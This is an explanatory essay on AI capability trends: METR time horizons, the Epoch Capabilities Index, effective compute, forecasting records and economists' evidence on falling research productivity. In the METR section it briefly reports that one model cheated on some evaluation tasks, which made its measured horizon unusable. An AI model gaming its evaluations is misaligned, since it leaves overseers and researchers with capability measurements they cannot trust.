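# Do diminishing research returns mean longer doubling times for AI capability?

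## What would it mean for AI's doubling times to lengthen?

A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double. Several measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters often summarize AI progress with a single doubling time and extend it into the future. Economists who study innovation have reason to distrust this extrapolation, because steady exponential progress in many industries has required more and more researchers as each improvement became harder to find. If the same holds in AI, and the people and computing power behind AI research cannot keep multiplying as they have, AI's doubling times should lengthen.

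Under exponential growth, the doubling time is constant. Growth is subexponential when the doubling time lengthens and superexponential when it shortens. The table shows an invented measure that starts at one hour and first doubles after six months. In the "lengthening" column, each later doubling takes two months longer than the one before it. In the "shortening" column, each takes one month less.

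| Doubling | Measure reaches | Constant: months elapsed | Lengthening: months elapsed | Shortening: months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 18 | 24 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 hours | 24 | 36 | 18 |
| 5 | 32 hours | 30 | 50 | 20 |

After two doublings the columns are only three months apart, which noisy data could easily hide. After five, the gap is two and a half years.

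AI can keep improving even as its doubling times lengthen. In the lengthening column, the first doubling adds one hour in six months and the fifth adds sixteen hours in fourteen months, so the gain per month is almost seven times larger during the fifth doubling than during the first. On an ordinary chart, that curve still gets steeper. The slowdown only becomes obvious on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Constant doubling times would give a straight line there, so lengthening ones appear as a line that gradually flattens.

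### Time horizon

The best-known measure of AI capability with a doubling time is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

To measure it, Kwa, West and colleagues first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and worked out how long each takes a person (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longest, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors, takes eight hours. The people timed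 were professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR took the geometric mean of their successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where METR had no usable timing, it used expert estimates. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), these estimates set the length of 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's later suite.

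Next, each AI system attempted every task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each system's results. Write *t* for the human time a task takes, *h* for the system's time horizon and *β* for the steepness of the curve. The probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is one half whatever the steepness, so the fitted *h* is the 50% time horizon. The steepness, *β*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. With that steepness, a system with a one-hour 50% horizon would succeed about 77% of the time on fifteen-minute tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks.

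A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the system works. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also does not apply to all kinds of work. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

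The time horizon of any single system is also quite uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. Doubling times are more certain, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every system's horizon and leaves the slope of the trend about the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those timings as large as the spread between people shifted individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

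Longer doubling times are also hard to interpret because equal multiples of time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. If a system improved at an even pace, its time horizon would grow quickly through that range and then more slowly, even though nothing about the research had changed. At very long horizons, the distortion could instead make doubling times shorter. A system able to finish tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so, as METR points out, there is a good argument that the horizon must at some stage grow superexponentially.

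METR came to regard the task suite's readings above 16 hours as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since updated the measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version adds tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

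### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Leading AI systems soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks), and those benchmarks then no longer distinguish them. To address this, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistics behind it. Every model has a capability *C*. Every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which reflects how widely its questions range in difficulty. The expected score is

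score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Because many models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can search for the values that best fit all the scores together. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link them. Epoch AI says the index now uses 41 benchmarks.

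The method assumes that one number can capture a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false but assume it for simplicity. They show that it fails for Anthropic's Claude models, which did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that includes images.

Epoch AI scaled the ECI so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no ceiling. Its zero is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to speak of the ECI doubling. Slower progress would appear as fewer points gained per year.

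The two measures are nonetheless closely related. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score is roughly linear in the logarithm of time horizon, and when the index launched, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of time horizon. A straight line on the ECI chart therefore shows much the same trend as an exponential curve on METR's. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) makes this point and also argues that neither axis measures capability itself, because the spacing of ECI scores depends on the curve that Epoch assumed, and the spacing of time horizons depends on how task length happens to track difficulty. If Lewis is right, and the argument is strong, the question "is AI capability slowing down?" can be answered only for a particular measure.

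### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

The argument from diminishing returns is easier to state for a quantity with a physical unit, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, so algorithmic efficiency by this measure was 700 times higher. Algorithmic progress is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and it includes gains from better data as well as better methods.

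Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer that triples its training compute and doubles its algorithmic efficiency has six times the effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the concept to isolate the contribution of better algorithms.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats time horizon as a function of effective compute. On that view, harder research is only one possible cause of longer doubling times. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each double once a year, effective compute doubles every six months. If algorithmic progress then falls to half its pace while training compute keeps growing as before, the doubling time for effective compute lengthens only to eight months. Doubling times for time horizon could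 also lengthen with no slowdown in research, if developers added compute more slowly or if each doubling of effective compute increased time horizon by a smaller factor.

### The argument

Research input means the effective amount of research effort, combining human researchers, computing power for experiments, and AI systems doing research.

1. Each proportional gain in AI technology, such as a doubling of algorithmic efficiency, takes more research than the one before.
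2. Research input has grown fast enough to hide this.
3. Research input cannot keep growing that fast.
4. Therefore AI's doubling times will lengthen.

Whether doubling times lengthen depends on how fast research input grows, as well as on how much harder research gets. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the previous one. If research input also doubles every year, efficiency can double every year indefinitely. If research input stops growing and the next doubling takes one year, the ones after it take two, four and eight. If research input keeps growing exponentially but at half the old rate, the doubling time rises from one year towards two and stays there. "Doubling times will lengthen" can therefore mean either a one-time shift to a slower steady pace or a slowdown that never ends, and the two would lead to very different forecasts.

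Whitfill and colleagues make a version of the argument based on computing power. In their model, halving the growth rate of research and training compute halves the growth rate of time horizon, which doubles its doubling time. This result depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, which they acknowledge is contestable. The assumption rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of hardware.

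Each premise needs different evidence. Studies of research productivity, meaning a technology's growth rate divided by the research input that produced it, test whether research gets harder. The standard example is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Evidence from semiconductors and drug discovery can show how common this pattern is, but only data on AI research can show how strong it is in AI. Records of how many people and how much experimental compute AI developers have used can help show whether growing input has hidden the difficulty. Projections of spending, hardware, electricity and the supply of researchers can help show whether that growth must slow.

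The measured trends in time horizon and the ECI are a weaker test of the conclusion than they look. Someone who accepts the first two premises would expect constant doubling times up to now, so a straight line on METR's chart cannot refute the claim that research is getting harder. It is also weak evidence about the future. The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's figures and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

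Critics of the argument have two main replies. The first is that AI research may not have reached steeply diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, judge that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. The second is that AI systems may do research themselves, so that research input keeps growing quickly even when the number of human researchers does not.

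## Have the measured doubling times lengthened so far?

Measured doubling times have shortened so far. Time horizon has doubled faster since 2023 than it did before, and the ECI has climbed faster since late 2024. It is harder to tell how much of this is a real change of pace, partly because the tasks METR used to measure the best models have become too easy for them.

### METR's readings

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the task suite and remeasured 14 models. The table gives the doubling times under both suites, with confidence intervals where METR reported them.

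| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using the original readings for the oldest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6 in a year. With 131 days it grows by a factor of about 7, and with 89 days about 17. The long-run figure does not show this change because it averages slow early years with fast recent ones.

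Some of the faster growth in the right-hand column comes from the change in tasks. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepens the trend line even though the models are the same. METR also had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which the public data cannot confirm or rule out. If they did, those tasks would take an average professional longer than METR recorded, and the true doubling time would be even shorter.

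A bigger worry is that Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so the leading models crossed this stretch at about the time the trend steepened. But the pace continued beyond it. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite, which works out to one doubling every 3.7 months.

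In 2026 the models reached the suite's ceiling. On May 8 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with its warning about readings above 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The lowest and highest are about four and a half doublings apart, which is more than a year and a half of progress even at 131 days per doubling. Time Horizon 1.1 can therefore no longer show whether the doubling time is changing.

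Kinniment and colleagues meant their November 20 update to raise this ceiling. They conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains on some capabilities but weaker performance on work that requires judgment. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

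A short doubling time on tasks that a program can check may therefore not carry over to research as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this objection using data OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and ECI scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed on real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. These results are a good reason not to read METR's horizons as forecasts of what AI can do inside a laboratory. They are much weaker evidence of a slowdown, because the growth data cover four months at one company, and a horizon can grow more slowly than METR's even if its own doubling time isn't lengthening.

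### The ECI's slope

The ECI can still measure the newest models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores on it began rising roughly twice as fast in late 2024, when AI developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues note that the new score is above the trend for earlier reasoning models, but caution that it is one data point. The best score has risen by 24 points in the 15 months since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, or about 19 points a year. If five points still correspond to one doubling of time horizon, that is a doubling about every three months. Nobody can check that conversion at horizons too long for METR's older tasks to measure.

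Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index on November 4, five days before Fable 5.2 appeared. The new Bayesian method produces a probability distribution for each model's capability, whereas the old one produced a best-fitting value with a less well-founded margin of error. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to justify its uncertainty estimates better and to compare models directly. The new method gives, for example, a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average, so the revision did not create the acceleration.

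Small differences at the top of the scale still need careful interpretation. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166, three points below the figure in *The Epoch Brief*. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that the new scores also depend on how Epoch AI treats perfect results. The index's formula approaches 100% without ever reaching it, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Epoch AI therefore clips perfect scores to a slightly lower value. The choice of value matters most for the strongest models, whose scores also determine whether the trend is bending.

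### Is the faster pace temporary?

Developers created reasoning models by greatly increasing reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts problems and is automatically rewarded for success. Some forecasters expect the resulting burst of progress to fade because reinforcement learning at first used only a small part of training compute, so developers could multiply it many times over without adding much to their total training compute. They can't keep doing this once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of the total.

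Suppose a developer spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning. Increasing that amount thirtyfold adds only 29% to the total. Another thirtyfold increase would multiply the new total by almost eight. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the developer's overall compute, and any progress that depended on its faster growth should slow.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, used this reasoning to predict that doubling times would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. It estimated that horizons were then doubling every three and a half months. Two years at that rate would leave horizons about ten times longer than the seven-month trend would have, so even a temporary boost would have brought forward about two years of progress. Developers can gain from moving compute into a neglected kind of training only once, so doubling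 times would lengthen when that gain ran out, even if new ideas were as easy to find as ever.

Later measurements do not support the claim, made by some readers of the post, that the slowdown had already begun. These readers argued that the 80% horizon had returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, and that measurement noise had inflated the newest 50% horizons. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that models reached an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026. METR put o3's 50% horizon at about two hours, and 80% horizons are usually about a fifth as long, which implies roughly 24 minutes for o3. Going from 24 minutes to three hours in a year means doubling about every four months.

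The 50% horizon also kept growing quickly into the spring. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have gone from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 16 hours only in autumn 2026, but by May METR already needed its warning about readings above 16 hours. In mid-January, the METR employee who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* made predictions for 2026, and a month later found the ones about software engineering much too conservative.

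The size of the original boost from reinforcement learning is also in doubt. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning might produce eight-hour horizons by then, which had not happened. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. If reinforcement learning sped up progress less than its advocates hoped, progress would also slow less when the growth of reinforcement learning slows.

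A better version of the temporary-boost argument looks at each company separately. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that the ECI's acceleration in 2024 came mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. Many people attribute the later break to AI systems helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggests it may be the same reinforcement-learning boost reaching Anthropic a year late. In that case, two successive one-time gains would have sped up progress at the frontier, which would slow when the second ran out.

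METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that progress has sped up instead. METR had access to scores for unreleased models on an internal version of the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders cannot properly check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

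Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but says the unreleased models do not. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart to allow for a jump, and the data fitted well with a slope 1.63 times as steep after the jump as before it. A delayed boost from reinforcement learning could still produce that steeper slope. These readings count against the prediction that the pace would fall back during 2026, but the same prediction for 2027 remains open.

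### Forecasts that expected a slowdown

In an October 2026 article, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters had expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours at the end of 2026, but it did so eight months earlier.

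Todd's own predictions were among those that proved too low. In August 2025 he expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September 2026. AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

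Todd's explanation for his errors is directly relevant to the temporary-boost argument. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or revert to the earlier one. He often forecast something halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

The forecasting record is less one-sided for 2025 alone. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Forecasting errors are also only indirect evidence about doubling times, since people can underestimate a steady exponential. Todd says he did some of this himself, because he had not fully allowed for the fact that a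 rise from 2% to 4% is as large on a logarithmic scale as one from 10% to 20%.

### From doubling times to research returns

Shortening doubling times are good evidence that a slowdown has not already begun. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI research is getting harder, because research input has been growing too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though only part of that money pays for research.

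If a technology's growth rate doubles while its research input quadruples, research productivity has halved, even though the technology is improving faster. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the recent history of AI is similar, in that each improvement in algorithms takes more work than the last, but growth in staff and computing power compensated well enough to keep progress steady. She also argues that faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so research input has to grow faster to maintain the new pace.

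The trends imply that growth in people, compute and AI assistance has kept up with any increase in the difficulty of research. If returns have fallen steeply, these inputs must therefore have grown very fast.

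## What did economists find when they measured research productivity?

In almost every field where economists have measured research productivity, it has fallen, often more than tenfold over a few decades. In the best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb examined computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy as a whole. Most critics accept their data but disagree about what it means. The argument about AI can hold even if much of what the critics say is right, because it depends on a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

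### Growth divided by researchers

Bloom and colleagues were testing a theory that Paul Romer published in 1990. Unlike a machine, the same idea can be useful to everyone at once, so each new idea adds to a stock that all later researchers can build on. In Romer's model, a fixed number of researchers therefore keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate, and more researchers make it grow faster.

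By the mid-1990s this prediction looked wrong for the US, where the number of researchers had multiplied but the economy wasn't growing any faster. The theory could still be right, though, if the extra researchers had spread out over a wider range of products, so that the number working on each one had stayed about the same. To test this, Bloom and colleagues had to look at individual fields.

Economists compared each field's growth rate with its number of researchers, which they usually estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. Matt Clancy's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find? A Short Review of the Evidence*, written for the OECD, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Its effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years.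 The actual headcount may be lower, because the method counts spending on equipment and materials as if it paid for more scientists. Skilled wages have risen faster than consumer prices, so dividing by wages shows slower growth in research input, and therefore a smaller fall in productivity, than adjusting for inflation would.

### The results

The clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues added up research spending at dozens of semiconductor firms and estimated that the number of researchers rose more than 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip density kept doubling at the same rate, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or about 7% a year.

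The blog Nintil points out that the chip figures cover only the semiconductor industry, so an influx of low-paid university staff who contribute little is unlikely to explain the fall in measured research productivity.

A better objection is that transistor density is only one measure of a chip. Clancy cites an essay by Kressel, who agrees that doubling density has become harder but argues that progress on other measures, such as energy efficiency, remains strong. If so, the 18-fold figure exaggerates the fall in productivity. However, growing research did not even keep the pace of progress constant when measured by prices. *Measuring Moore's Law* finds that progress on this measure slowed for memory chips, custom chips and Intel microprocessors, although the evidence on Intel is mixed.

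The table compares chips with the other cases.

| Field | What improved | Period | Rise in research input | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistor density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Four US crops | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 6-fold to 24-fold | 4-fold (cotton) to 52-fold (corn) |
| Cancer, counting clinical trials | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
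| Cancer, counting papers | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| US economy | Total factor productivity | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Corn has the largest fall because its yields grew more slowly while research on them rose more than twentyfold.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues found that each new drug also came to need far more research. They also looked at years of life saved through lower death rates from cancer and heart disease, measuring research by the number of scientific papers or clinical trials instead of by spending. In the two cancer rows, productivity fell almost fivefold by one of these counts and hardly at all by the other.

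In cancer research, productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. Each published clinical trial saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues conclude that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. AI could be in such an early phase, so falling productivity in older fields doesn't show that productivity in AI research has begun to fall.

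Economists compared research spending at publicly traded firms with growth in sales, employment, sales per employee and stock-market value. On average, a firm needed about 15 times as many researchers as 30 years earlier to achieve the same rate of sales growth. According to Clancy, Boeing and Hünermund also found declines in research productivity in China and Germany. Firms can move into whatever technology pays best, so the results are not tied to one aging product. But the test is weakened because sales depend on many things besides research, such as market size.

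The figure for the whole economy uses total factor productivity, the part of output that labor and capital do not explain. It implies that the US has had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant. Of all the results, this one is the least reliable measure of technology. Clancy cites work by Vollrath that traces much of the slowdown in growth since 2000 to causes such as consumers spending more on services and workers moving less often for jobs.

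How much research productivity falls depends on both how steeply returns diminish and how far the technology advances. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, at 7% a year compared with about 5%, but chips were improving much faster. Chip density doubled 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014 while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so keeping up the pace took only about 14% more researchers after each doubling. For the whole economy, *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* gives the difficulty parameter implied by Bloom and colleagues' data as about 3, which means that keeping up the pace takes eight times as many researchers each time the economy's productivity doubles.

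The two numbers are not directly comparable, because doubling a country's productivity is a much greater achievement than doubling the density of its chips. But they show that a forecaster can learn little from the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find". Slow growth in research input would be enough to keep AI's doubling times constant if AI resembles chips, but even very fast growth might not be enough if it resembles the whole economy.

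### Why research might get harder

The simplest explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. They tend to start with the projects they expect to yield the most for the least effort, so the remaining projects are harder or less valuable.

The economist Benjamin Jones proposed another cause, the burden of knowledge. New researchers must learn what their predecessors discovered before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they have to train longer or specialize more narrowly, and narrow specialists need larger teams to cover the same ground. Jones found that inventors' age at their first invention and the size of their teams have both risen. The average age at which mathematicians first publish in leading journals has also risen. These trends fit the theory, but *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jones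 used a model to connect them to slower growth and did not show the connection in data.

It matters a great deal for AI which explanation is right. Each human researcher spends years learning a field, but developers can copy a trained AI system along with everything it has learned. AI systems that do research could therefore ease the burden of knowledge. They could not bring back easy discoveries already made, but they might make the hard ones faster.

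Research productivity can also fall for reasons unrelated to how many good ideas remain. Researchers may duplicate each other's work. As research expands, it may also draw in less talented researchers. Ekerdt and Wu, cited by Fort and colleagues, show that this lowers average productivity only temporarily. Other economists suggest that researchers have become less productive because they have too little equipment. The equivalent in AI would be a shortage of computing power for experiments.

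### Percentage gains and absolute gains

Some critics, including Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* on an early version of the paper, ask why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The choice matters in Clancy's simplified account of US corn, where agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008 while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. As a percentage, the annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would call this falling research productivity. Their critics would reply that constant effort is still producing constant gains, so ideas are no harder to find.

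The critics' definition of "harder to find" is reasonable, but it still implies longer doubling times for AI. Crop yields that grow by 1.5 bushels a year take 67 years to rise from 100 bushels to 200, and another 133 years to reach 400. Likewise, if a fixed amount of research adds a fixed amount to algorithmic efficiency or time horizon each year, each doubling will take longer than the last.

The choice of scale still matters, because a constant absolute gain on one scale, such as ECI points, can be a constant percentage gain on another, such as time horizon.

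This dispute doesn't apply to the cancer results, which count years of life saved rather than percentage improvements. The absolute gain per clinical trial has shrunk since the mid-1980s, so research productivity in that field has fallen by the critics' standard as well.

### New technologies and delayed results

Guzey and Rischel, whose critique Clancy also reviews, argue that technological progress comes mostly from inventing new kinds of technology. Once someone has invented the car, it matters little if breeding faster horses gets harder every year. A study that follows one technology would show falling research productivity even if researchers were moving to more productive fields.

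Nintil compares this to mining, where each mine runs out and progress depends on opening new ones. Bloom and colleagues anticipated the problem, which is one reason they also studied medicine, firms and the whole economy. Medicine has moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy, but saving a year of life still takes more research than it used to. New fields have evidently not appeared fast enough, or been productive enough, to offset the decline within old ones.

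The objection still matters for AI, where reasoning models offered a new way to improve performance just as older methods might have been running out. A study of one training method could find steeply diminishing returns and miss the gains from a new one. Time horizon and the ECI do not have this problem because they measure what a system can do regardless of how its developers built it.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers in the same year. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many later years and can lose value. In agriculture, for example, pests adapt, so some research is needed just to keep yields from falling.

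Delays alone are unlikely to explain the result for chips. If research grows by 7% a year and takes five years to produce results, using the current number of researchers overstates the relevant input by about 40% throughout the period, which leaves the trend unchanged. The measured trend is wrong only if research starts growing faster or more slowly. That could easily happen in AI. If results take one year to arrive and research input goes from doubling every year to tripling, research productivity would appear to fall by a third even though each unit of research achieved as much as before.

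### Harder to find or harder to sell

An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that researchers still produce good ideas at the old rate, but markets have become worse at turning them into growth. For example, crop yields could stagnate because farmers did not buy better seeds, even if scientists kept developing them. Bloom and colleagues' method would count that as a fall in research productivity.

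Much of the evidence comes from Fort and colleagues, who linked US patents to census records on firms from 1977 to 2021. They used patents as a direct measure of ideas and examined separately how research spending leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research had risen across US firms since 1977. The ratio fell among publicly traded firms, which earlier studies had often relied on, but those firms account for a shrinking share of patents. When a firm spent 10% more on research, it went on to obtain about 2.5% more patents at the beginning of the period, but 4.7% more by 2016. These figures are correlations within firms and do not prove that the spending caused the patents.

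Fort and colleagues also tested whether patents had become less valuable as ideas. Breakthrough patents, which differ in wording from earlier patents but resemble later ones, also increased relative to spending. Asterisk, using a 2025 version of the study, reports that firms produced three times as many per dollar as in 1977. The relationship between a firm's patent growth and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken. However, the growth that firms achieved for reasons other than their own patents declined.

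Asterisk offers competition between firms as an explanation. Decker and colleagues found that the average firm's productivity was growing as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share from more productive ones. Akcigit and Ates found that firms trailing their industry's leaders now catch up more slowly. Either trend could reduce national growth without any decline in research. But Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may be benefiting less from each other's ideas, which would be partly a problem with ideas.

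*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), by Ando, Bessen and Wang, reached a similar conclusion about US manufacturing. It found that research had become more effective at raising a firm's productivity, but that innovations were becoming obsolete faster as rivals overtook them. Research can then bring each company good returns while adding less to the economy as a whole.

These studies are good evidence that a shortage of ideas doesn't explain all of the slowdown in economic growth, but much weaker evidence against diminishing returns in the sense that matters for AI. One reason is that patents cover only some of the ideas that firms produce, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. A company that finds a better way to train an AI model, for instance, may keep its method secret.

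The studies also use different measures. Fort and colleagues count new patents per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. If the stock of ideas triples while each dollar produces 50% more new ideas, percentage growth per dollar halves. Rising patents per dollar are therefore evidence against the view that past discoveries make new ones harder to find in absolute terms, but they are compatible with the view that each further percentage gain takes more research. The argument about AI depends only on the second view.

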